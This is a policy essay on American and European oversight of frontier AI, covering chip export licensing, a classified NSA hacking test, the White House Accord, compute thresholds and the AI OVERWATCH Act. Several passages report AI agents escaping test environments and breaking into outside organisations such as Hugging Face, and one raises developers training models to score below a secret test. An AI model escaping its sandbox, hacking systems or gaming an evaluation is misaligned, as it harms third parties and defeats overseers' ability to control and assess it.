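BIS is a small bureau for the decisions it makes. It has roughly 600 employees, and in 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, complained that its budget of about $200 million would buy only a few fighter jets. Reuters reported in 2025 that BIS had handled about 38,000 licence applications in the 2023 fiscal year, taking 38 days on average and refusing 2%. Even if all its employees had worked only on applications that year, they could have spent about 28 hours on each, compared with the roughly 89,000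 hours the NRC spent on an average combined reactor licence.

Most export licences are for routine goods and need far less than 28 hours, so the average is a poor measure of how well BIS reviews a large chip sale. The bureau's capacity to check on buyers afterwards is a bigger worry. S&P Global reports that BIS asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. But more money won't help much if the bureau doesn't use its existing powers. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, by July 2026 BIS hadn't added a company to its export blacklist since October 2025, its longest gap since 2008. Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked Kessler whether Congress should look at the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

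Kessler also told the committee that BIS relies on another Commerce Department office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to test AI models. This division of labour seems reasonable, and CAISI already had an agreement to test Anthropic's models before release. But the House hearing didn't establish what CAISI had concluded about the jailbreak, or whether it had reached a conclusion before Lutnick signed the letter.

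Technical knowledge in the White House depended on a few people. Sacks had stepped back from daily work, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was due to leave by the end of June. Axios reports that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was losing a senior adviser while arguing with Bessent over how much Treasury should be involved. A commission with fixed terms would also have lost people, but probably not several in the same month.

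### A testing system nobody can read

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which created a procedure for deciding when a new model was too dangerous to release without preparation. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which systems are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", whom they choose together with the government. Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the process and only have to consult Commerce.

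Trump's order states that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This was still true after June 12, since Lutnick relied on ECRA rather than the order. But the two measures together work much like a licence. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's procedure. On June 26 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and 12 days later it got approval for a wide release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar view and added that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company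 had to do to win approval.

Officials met the main AI companies at the White House on August 4 to settle the voluntary framework, then kept it private. Smaller AI labs were unhappy with the secrecy (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026). In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The administration was still refusing in early November, according to The Information.

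If the NSA published its hacking test, developers could train their models to score below the threshold, and attackers would learn which weaknesses the government was looking for. These are good reasons to keep the test secret, but they don't apply to the rules about how long a review may take, how the government picks trusted partners, or where a rejected company can appeal. The order doesn't define "trusted partner", and Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that it also sets no limit on how long partners' privileged access may last, so a model might never reach the general public. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving early access to its own party's national committee and refusing the other's.

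The secrecy also makes it hard to judge the system's speed. GPT-5.6 took 12 days, but outsiders can't tell whether the NSA finished its tests in that time or whether OpenAI had better relations with the White House than Anthropic did.

### A constitution on one page

On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, and posted the text on social media. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page document with four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. The companies also agreed to stop their AI tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic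 had both recently reported such hacking by their agents.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only a start, and its text leaves room for future laws or regulations. In December the White House announced that the companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies thus had about three months from signing to hire an auditor, while the NRC took two months just to accept the Vogtle application for review.

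That speed was possible because the Accord requires little that the companies hadn't already agreed to and lets each company choose its own auditor. It doesn't cover developers that didn't sign, however large their training runs.

The Accord may prove more enforceable than a moral promise because of who is in charge of it. In October Trump chose the director of national intelligence and the FTC's chairman to lead a task force on AI (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The FTC can sue a company for deceiving its customers, and it has long treated a broken public promise as deception, so it could sue a company that announced an independent audit and didn't carry one out. But since *Slaughter* the president can dismiss the FTC's chairman for any reason, including suing one of the six companies or declining to sue another.

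## Training-compute thresholds set by executive order and by statute

A compute threshold, unlike the White House Accord, covers every developer whose training run is large enough. Since 2023, a US president, the EU's legislature and three American states have adopted thresholds with similar duties attached. No other compute rule has been adopted by so many kinds of institution. Comparisons between these institutions are imperfect, because the European threshold is a tenth of the American one and only the presidential order has faced a transfer of power to a political opponent.

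### A reporting rule that lasted 448 days

Executive Order 14110, which Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports, under the Defense Production Act, from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that could, for example, make it much easier for a non-expert to build a biological weapon. Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) required developers to describe their current and planned training, say who held the model weights and how they protected them, and share their safety-test results. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

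Commerce was supposed to define which models and clusters counted, after consulting State, Defense, Energy and the director of national intelligence, and to keep the definition current. Until it did, the interim threshold for models was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the developer trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. The interim threshold for clusters was 10^20 operations a second in a single data centre, which would take about 44,000 B200s.

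By January 29, 2024, 91 days after Biden signed the executive order, Commerce was demanding reports, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*. The public learned this from the department's social media accounts, because Commerce hadn't published a rule or notice. Earlier administrations had mostly used the part of the Defense Production Act that Commerce relied on for one-time industry surveys, so an open-ended reporting duty was unusual. The Institute still considers the critics' main legal objections weak.

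In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports and kept the 10^26 threshold. It had not finalized the rule when Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. For the rest of that year, no American government collected reports based on the size of a training run.

### How the EU can change its number

The EU took much longer to start. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that Parliament and the Council of member-state ministers added the chapter on general-purpose models during negotiations. The law is dated June 13, 2024, but developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It sent its first formal questions to developers 802 days after the law's date, while Biden's order lasted little more than half that long.

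The EU's threshold is easier to update than most statutory numbers. The AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend that figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance because algorithms have improved.

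The Commission changes the threshold through a delegated act, a rule it makes under powers given to it by the legislature. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*, the Commission consults experts chosen by the member states, adopts the new figure and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time. Each then has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The new figure becomes law if neither objects in that time, or sooner if both say they have no objection. To object, Parliament needs a majority of all its members and the Council needs a qualified majority.

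Either the European Parliament or the Council, acting alone, can block a compute threshold set by the Commission, and either can revoke the Commission's delegated power entirely at any time. Under *INS v. Chadha*, a US statute couldn't give either house of Congress these powers.

The EU's 10^25 threshold also creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer above it can argue that its model's specific characteristics mean it poses no such risk, and the Commission must decide whether the argument holds up. Under *Article 52*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that "systemic risk" works less as a concrete threshold than as a stand-in for uncertainty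 about these models. The 10^25 figure therefore gives companies less certainty than they might expect, but the Commission can act on a dangerous model that the law's drafters did not foresee.

### The AI Office's first four months of enforcement

The AI Office is part of the Commission, so it isn't an independent agency. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents and access to models for testing, and to order developers to reduce risks. It can also fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with €50 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion.

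The office has few people to use these powers. Days before enforcement began, its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

On August 24 the office sent its first requests for information. They went to more than 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*, so the unit had roughly one evaluator per company. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler's firm represents AI companies in the EU, and he found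 the office very cooperative before August. The office now expects companies to have their documentation ready.

An inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic will test the office much harder. Over the summer, AI agents from both companies escaped their test environments and reached outside organisations. One group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered the inquiry in October, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The companies can point to the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market. The Commission could reply that its guidelines count a model's life from the start of its main training run, and that developers of systemic-risk models must manage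 the risks throughout.

Formal EU cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or slip into January, about six months after the break-in, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). The US Commerce Department acted faster against Anthropic's Fable 5, taking three days, but companies facing EU cases will know which law they are accused of breaking and can respond before they pay a fine.

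### Three states take up the 10^26 figure

The 10^26 threshold remained in use after Biden's order ended because state legislatures adopted it. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Developers of these models must publish a report when they release a new one and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. The state can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

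New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses the same compute and revenue figures but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, note that SB 315 follows the California and New York models and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

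California's legislature kept control of the compute threshold in SB 53. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to its definitions each year, starting by January 1, 2027, but changing them requires a new bill. A bill passed in the autumn of 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency change its thresholds by regulation from 2027, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

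The federal government has so far failed to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing them in a budget bill, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which criticizes state laws for sometimes regulating beyond the state's own borders. Although Trump had revoked a federal reporting standard for AI models 325 days earlier, the order directs the FCC's chairman to start a proceeding on whether to adopt a similar one that would displace conflicting state laws.

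An executive order alone can't cancel a state law. The FCC can do so only under powers Congress gave it, which concern communication by wire and radio. After *Loper Bright*, a court would decide for itself whether those powers cover training an AI model, and they probably don't. The order didn't deter New York's governor, who signed the RAISE Act later that month. An act of Congress would be a much greater threat to state laws. Beier and MacCarthy want federal law to fully replace state law on biological weapons and cybersecurity while leaving consumer protection to the states, which would displace a large part of all three laws.

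### One training run under each regime

Training a language model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would take a little over 15 days on 10,000 B200s running at peak speed.

| Regime | Trigger | Duties for this run |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, while it was in force | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 on mainly biological data | None for the model |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^23 FLOP for basic duties, 10^25 for systemic risk | Both sets of duties, if the developer offers the model in the EU |
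| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | None yet |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | None |
| Illinois, SB 315, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | Almost certainly none |

The run is 300 times the size at which the European Commission begins to treat a language model as general-purpose (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*), so the developer must document the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The run is also three times the EU's systemic-risk threshold, so the developer must notify the AI Office without delay (EUbusiness). The EU AI Act allows at most two weeks from when the developer knows that the model will cross the threshold, which could be before training starts. The developer must then test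 the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents.

The American results depend on details that have little to do with the model's abilities. Under Biden's order, the owner of the 10,000 chips would have had nothing to report. If the same run had used 50,000 B200s in one building, it would have taken about three days, and the owner would have had to report the cluster because it could exceed 10^20 operations a second. In California, the developer would cross the threshold if it later used more than another 7 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning.

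The NSA's classified hacking test might also bring this model under the current federal system, but the developer couldn't tell in advance whether it would, as it can with a FLOP count.

### How a threshold goes out of date

The main objection to compute thresholds is that a fixed number covers less of the risk each year, because developers need less compute to reach the same capability. Epoch AI estimates that the compute required halves every eight months. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP entered into force in August 2024. At Epoch's rate, a developer could by December 2026 match a 10^25 model from August 2024 with about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the threshold. Beier and MacCarthy call the European and Biden thresholds arbitrary because they measure computing power rather than risk. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk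 is uncertain and keeps changing.

The threshold also becomes too low as companies train larger models. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told the law firm Pinsent Masons that many models had probably passed it, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a developer could reach the frontier with less compute. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, a threshold that identified frontier models in August 2024 would now have to be about 2.5 × 10^26.

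The Commission could therefore defend cutting its figure to about a tenth or raising it 25-fold. The right choice depends on whether the threshold is meant to find dangerous models or the most advanced ones. The Act is closer to the second, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is no less dangerous because a rival has built a more capable model. The legislature would have done better to settle the threshold's purpose itself, since that is a choice about what the law is for, and leave the Commission to work out the number.

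Defenders reply that the threshold is only a first filter. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use compute to decide which models deserve a closer look, and then judge the risk by other evidence. Nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists, but a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts training, and a regulator can check that figure against cloud companies' records. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer has to do some paperwork and testing, which is a much smaller harm than missing a dangerous model.

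I find this reply convincing for the EU, where a developer can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. It is much weaker for California. SB 53 imposes no duties for a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, however dangerous it is, and no official can designate it. Because California relies on the threshold alone, an outdated threshold does more harm there. Even in the EU, someone has to notice a dangerous model below the threshold, and a unit of 36 people will be busy with the companies above it.

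### Who could revise the threshold fastest

| Who revises | Steps | Time needed | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, under Order 14110 | Consult four other officials and issue a new definition | Probably weeks | Proposed keeping 10^26 and ran out of time |
| European Commission, by delegated act | Consult national experts, adopt the figure, wait for objections | Three to six months after adoption, unless both bodies agree sooner | Still 10^25 in late July 2026 |
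| EU legislature, by amending the Act | Commission proposal, then agreement between Parliament and Council | Under eight months for the 2026 amendments | Left the figure alone |
| California legislature | Annual recommendation, bill, governor's signature | About a year | First recommendation due by January 1, 2027 |

The executive could clearly change the threshold fastest, but the EU's legislature was quicker than its reputation suggests. The Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that Parliament approved them on June 16 and the Council on June 29, and that the final text dates from July 8. However, the legislature had to act before August, when the rules for high-risk AI systems that the amendments postponed were due to apply. It would have no such deadline for updating a threshold that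 is slowly going out of date.

The longest wait for a delegated act, six months, would do little harm. At Epoch AI's rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls by about 40% in that time, and the Commission could allow for this when it set the new threshold. The Commission has had the power to change the threshold since August 2024 but hadn't used it two years later, although its spokesman had said the threshold should change over time. Commerce didn't revise its figure either, though it could have acted much faster.

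A legislature could make revision automatic, for example by passing a statute that halves the threshold every eight months unless an agency publishes reasons for a different figure. The schedule would eventually be wrong, since algorithms won't improve at a constant rate, but the threshold would keep falling unless an official acted to stop it. California's threshold, by contrast, stays at 10^26 operations until the legislature passes a new bill.

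## Congress's attempts to take authority over compute, 2025 to 2026

Congress gave the executive branch control over chip exports in ECRA, and it needs another statute to take back any of that control. Since 2025, members of both parties have been trying to pass one covering chip sales to China. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three export bills to the annual defence bill. The most important is the AI OVERWATCH Act, which copies the procedure Congress has used for 50 years to review arms sales.

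### How Congress reviews arms sales

Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the executive must notify Congress 30 days before it approves a large arms sale, or 15 days before if the buyer is a NATO member or another close ally. Congress can use that time to pass a joint resolution of disapproval, which the president has been able to veto since *Chadha*. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, counts about 300 resolutions introduced under this procedure, none of which has blocked a sale.

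Most of the bargaining takes place before the 30 days begin. The State Department tells the responsible committees about a planned sale in confidence, typically 20 to 40 days ahead, and their staff ask for classified briefings on who will use the weapons and why. The chair or the senior minority member of a committee can place a hold on the sale. No statute requires the department to respect a hold, but it generally won't send the formal notice until the two sides have settled the objection. A public fight would embarrass the foreign buyer and might provoke Congress into tightening the law.

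A congressional resolution to block an arms sale can change the sale even if it fails. In 1986 both chambers voted to stop Ronald Reagan from selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. Reagan removed the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the package and vetoed the resolution, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him, 66 to 34.

The 300 failures are a poor measure of the procedure's effect. They leave out every sale that an administration shrank, delayed or never proposed because a committee objected. Outsiders can't count those sales because the talks are confidential.

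The informal part of Congress's review of arms sales works only while the executive cooperates. In 2019 the first Trump administration used an emergency clause to skip the review of sales to Saudi Arabia. In February 2025 the second ignored a committee hold and sent Congress formal notice of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel. The committee's only remedy was a joint resolution, which Trump could have vetoed.

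### Two tiers of chips

Representative Brian Mast, a Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in the House. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a Senate version in April 2026 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The details below come from the Senate bill as introduced (*AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2026).

The bill divides data centre chips into "covered" and "restricted" ones. BIS may license covered chips for China after notifying Congress, and it must refuse every licence for restricted chips. The same rules apply to Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, and to companies headquartered in any of these countries, wherever the chips would go.

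| | Covered chips | Restricted chips |
|---|---|---|
| Processing power | 4,800 TPP or more, or as little as 1,600 if the chip packs it into a small area | 21,000 TPP or more, or 1,600 if the chip is extremely dense |
| Chips first sold after January 1, 2026 | Same test | Any chip that passes the processing test for covered chips |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,400 gigabytes a second or more | No test |
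| Examples | Nvidia's H200 and H20 | Nvidia's B200 |
| What BIS must do | Certify the sale to two committees and wait 30 days | Refuse |

The second row is meant to stop Nvidia from designing another chip just under the limits, but the test for new chips doesn't include memory bandwidth. The H20, with a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, falls just below the processing limits and is covered only because of its fast memory. If Nvidia launched a new chip with the same specifications, BIS could still license it after notifying Congress.

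For a covered chip, BIS must send the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee the application, along with details of the buyer, the quantity and the proposed conditions. It must also certify that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking capabilities, even indirectly. Two other certifications concern the supply of chips to Americans and the American lead over China in total computing power. The director of national intelligence can add a dissenting assessment.

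Officials who took the first certificate literally could hardly ever sign it for a large Chinese cloud company, but a less scrupulous official could sign it anyway. The bill would insert these rules into the part of ECRA that Congress exempted from ordinary lawsuits against agencies, so a court probably couldn't examine whether the certificate was true, and only the committees could object.

Unlike the arms sales law, the bill has no emergency waiver. Khawam finds this defensible because arms sales go mostly to friendly governments that might suddenly need weapons, while no plausible emergency would require selling AI chips to China or Iran.

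On the day it became law, the bill would also cancel every existing licence to sell covered chips to these countries. From then until two weeks after the Commerce Secretary gave Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", BIS would have to refuse new applications within one business day. The text sets no deadline for the strategy, but an administration that wanted to resume sales would have good reason to write it quickly.

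The thresholds stay frozen for 24 months after the strategy arrives. Later changes need 30 days' consultation with Congress, a finding that they won't harm national security, and a majority vote of the interagency committee on export licences. The vote would give more power to the Pentagon, the State Department and the Energy Department, because the committee's chair, a Commerce official, currently decides disputed licences alone. BIS could still refuse licences for weaker chips under its ordinary powers, so the freeze mainly prevents it from loosening controls.

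### One application, day by day

Suppose the Victory Strategy is finished and Nvidia wants to sell 20,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company. The table assumes that State, Defense and Energy agree to the sale, that BIS needs only six days to prepare its certificates, and that Congress passes a joint resolution in two weeks, which would be very fast.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nvidia applies to BIS |
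| 9 | Deadline for BIS to pass the application to the other departments |
| 39 | Deadline for their recommendations |
| 45 | The two committees receive the certificates, and the 30 days begin |
| 59 | Both chambers have passed a resolution of disapproval, and it reaches the president |
| 71 | Last day for the president to veto it |
| 75 | BIS may issue the licence |

The president has ten days to veto a bill, not counting Sundays, so Congress would have about four days to override him with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If the resolution reached him more than about 18 days after the certificates arrived, he could hold it until BIS issued the licence. Congress could still override him later and stop delivery of any remaining Nvidia chips.

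The Senate bill lacks the extra waiting days that solve this problem in the 2017 sanctions law on Russia. It also lacks a fast-track rule like the one in the arms sales law, which lets a simple majority of senators force a vote on the resolution and pass it. Without that rule, opponents could delay the resolution until 60 senators voted to end debate, and the 30 days would probably run out first. The House version does provide for a joint resolution, according to Khawam.

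When certificates arrive between July 10 and September 7, the waiting period is 60 days, so an application could take 105 days. That is nearly three times BIS's average for all licences, though large chip sales to China presumably already take longer than average.

### From the GAIN AI Act to the defence bill

Congress's first attempt, the GAIN AI Act, would have made American chip companies offer their AI chips to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate passed it in 2025 as part of its defence bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final version. The Star's *Trump signs defence bill restricting investment in Chinese tech, military firms* (2025) reports that the White House opposed the provision after Nvidia protested.

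The GAIN AI Act's idea of giving American customers priority survived in a weaker form in the January H200 rule and in a similar certificate in the OVERWATCH bill. The act would have bound later administrations, whereas BIS can drop the condition in its rule at any time.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42 to 2 on January 21, 2026, six days after the H200 rule took effect. In the days before the vote, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill in strikingly similar posts, two of which misspelled "AI" with a lowercase L. Nobody has established who was behind the campaign. Mast blamed Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed the bill. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied "Correct" to a post that described the bill as an attack on presidential authority.

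Chipmakers and American AI developers had different interests, because chipmakers earn money from Chinese customers that the developers compete with. Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared selling China advanced chips to selling North Korea nuclear weapons.

*Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (WBIW, 2026) reports that Banks got his version of the act into the Senate's defence bill in July. Two related bills, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, were also added to the defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Chinese government denounced them as a threat to global supply chains. At that point the three bills had got about as far as the GAIN AI Act had a year earlier.

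Huang resigned from Nvidia on November 12 over an affair with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China, and he returned to the job 11 days later. On the day he resigned, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a consensus on limiting chip exports to China was growing, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Huang answered questions from two House committees on December 1 and from the Senate Banking Committee on December 3.

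Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, publicly backed the chip measures for the first time that day, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last the negotiators needed.

The bills had support from both parties months before the scandal, so the scandal can't explain why they existed. It may explain why negotiators kept them in the larger bill after dropping the GAIN AI Act. If so, Congress needed both a year of work and an unrelated personal scandal to reach agreement. The agreement came 360 days after Trump announced the H200 sales, and the larger bill still wasn't law.

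Darrell West of Brookings told Marketplace (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill, because he wants more military spending and money for the Iran war. But Trump vetoed a defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him nine days later, by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Similar majorities for military spending could protect the chip measures, even if many of those members wouldn't override a veto for the chip measures alone.

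### What the licence records showed

On November 19 Mast published records of BIS's chip licences for China. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The committee also said that some of Nvidia's applications relied on companies that might be fronts for smugglers.

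Mast didn't need a new law to do this. ECRA keeps licence applications confidential but requires BIS to show them to the responsible committees when a chair or senior minority member asks. A committee can publish them if it decides that secrecy is against the national interest. So Congress already had the same kind of right to information that had made its old nuclear committee powerful, and the president couldn't veto its use. Even so, the public didn't learn the total until ten months after the H200 rule.

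Approval of a licence doesn't guarantee that the chips are delivered. Chinese officials had discouraged purchases, and Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s. The records still show a weakness in the OVERWATCH review. BIS would certify each licence separately. One sale of 20,000 chips makes almost no difference to the American lead in computing power, but forty-four such sales would add up to 880,000 chips. The committees would have to keep their own running total, or Congress could write a yearly limit into the statute.

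### The terms of the December agreement

Negotiators hadn't published the final text by December 4. Faisal, relying on Bloomberg's reporting, describes the following terms, which could still change.

| Bill | Main requirement | Who would apply it |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | No Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months, and 30 days for Congress to block other licences | BIS, watched by two committees |
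| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or stock monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad | Commerce, which would write the requirement |
| MATCH Act | Limits on selling and servicing chipmaking machines in China | Commerce, after allies have had 150 days to adopt matching rules |

The agreement also restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. BIS had already done this in its November rule, but a statute would stop the executive from withdrawing the restriction in the next trade truce.

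Shortening the 24 months in Banks's bill to 18 could determine which president gets to change the limits. The freeze in Banks's bill would last until early 2029 at the earliest, when Trump will be leaving office. An 18-month period starting with a signature in late December 2026 would end in June 2028. If it works like the original freeze, Trump's officials would then have almost seven months to raise the thresholds, subject to any conditions that survived the negotiations.

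The threat of legislation had already changed Nvidia's behaviour. The day before Huang's House interview, Dille (2026) reported the company's new compliance measures in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*. According to Faisal, one measure requires smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install software that lets the American government audit where their chips are. This covers part of what the Chip Security Act would require, but Nvidia could drop the policy once attention moves elsewhere.

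### A procedure or a ban

Khawam would rather extend the review procedure to the most advanced chips than ban their sale. He argues that a ban reflects one assessment of the threat at one political moment and stays in force through inertia after the reasons for it have gone. The arms sales law has lasted 50 years in part because it sets a procedure for deciding on sales without dictating the outcome. An administration can also quietly withdraw a sale after hearing that Congress objects, which spares both sides a public defeat.

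The history of satellite exports supports his worry about inertia. In 1998 Congress was investigating whether two American companies had helped China improve its rockets while studying failed satellite launches. It used that year's defence bill to move commercial satellites onto the list of weapons, which put the State Department in charge of licensing their export to every country. European manufacturers began advertising satellites free of American parts. Congress didn't let the president undo the change until January 2013, and it kept the restrictions on China.

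That law was harmful mainly because it restricted sales to friendly countries as well as to China. The OVERWATCH bill avoids this mistake by banning sales only to adversaries. It would also loosen some controls elsewhere by letting approved American cloud companies install covered chips in most other countries without a licence, provided they keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and pass yearly audits.

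The main objection to relying on review alone is that it can't stop a president who is determined to sell. Trump wouldn't need the committees' goodwill to sell the H200 as much as the State Department needs it to sell fighters. Khawam concedes that the informal system depends on an executive that accepts congressional oversight as legitimate, and that the bill's drafters probably couldn't assume this one would. The long life of the arms sales law is also weaker evidence than it looks, because presidents have had little reason to fight for the repeal of a procedure that has never stopped them.

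A ban also solves the credibility problem in the flood-plain example, since Nvidia would gain nothing by making Blackwells for China and then asking for permission to sell them. Under the review procedure, it could still hope that the president would approve the sales and veto any attempt by Congress to block them.

The two-tier design combines the approaches sensibly, since models of delegation recommend a fixed limit on the most harmful choices, with discretion below it, when legislators distrust their agent. But the tier under review will shrink. Nearly every powerful chip launched since January 2026 falls under the ban, so once Nvidia and AMD stop making the H200 and its rivals, the committees will have little left to review except older stock and chips like the H20. After a few years the law would amount to a ban on nearly all new training chips until BIS used its power to move the thresholds.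 By then China may be making chips as good as the ones the law forbids, in which case the ban would cost American companies sales without slowing China down.

### How much the delay would cost

Chipmakers object that notification adds delay and uncertainty to every sale. Thirty days is about 4% of the two years between Nvidia's chip generations. That delay matters to a buyer fitting out a data centre, but it is short compared with the months companies have spent waiting for the US and Chinese governments to change their policies. Notification would delay few Nvidia sales at present, because the company has told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there last quarter.

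The objection applies more strongly to the temporary prohibition, which has no fixed end, and to the cancellation of existing licences. A company that had met every condition and ordered components would lose its sale. Congress could have exempted licences for chips already built, but that would have encouraged a rush of applications before the bill passed.

The ban on advanced chips is the bigger commercial threat. Khawam estimates that it would close a market worth tens of billions of dollars as new generations of chips arrive. At the December 3 hearing, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the GAIN AI Act, and asked why he now supported legislation. Huang also acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Chip equipment makers have won a concession on the MATCH Act. Negotiators replaced an outright ban on servicing restricted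 machines in China with a requirement to ask for American permission. The change matters to ASML, which expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China.

### Three bills for a regulator inside Commerce

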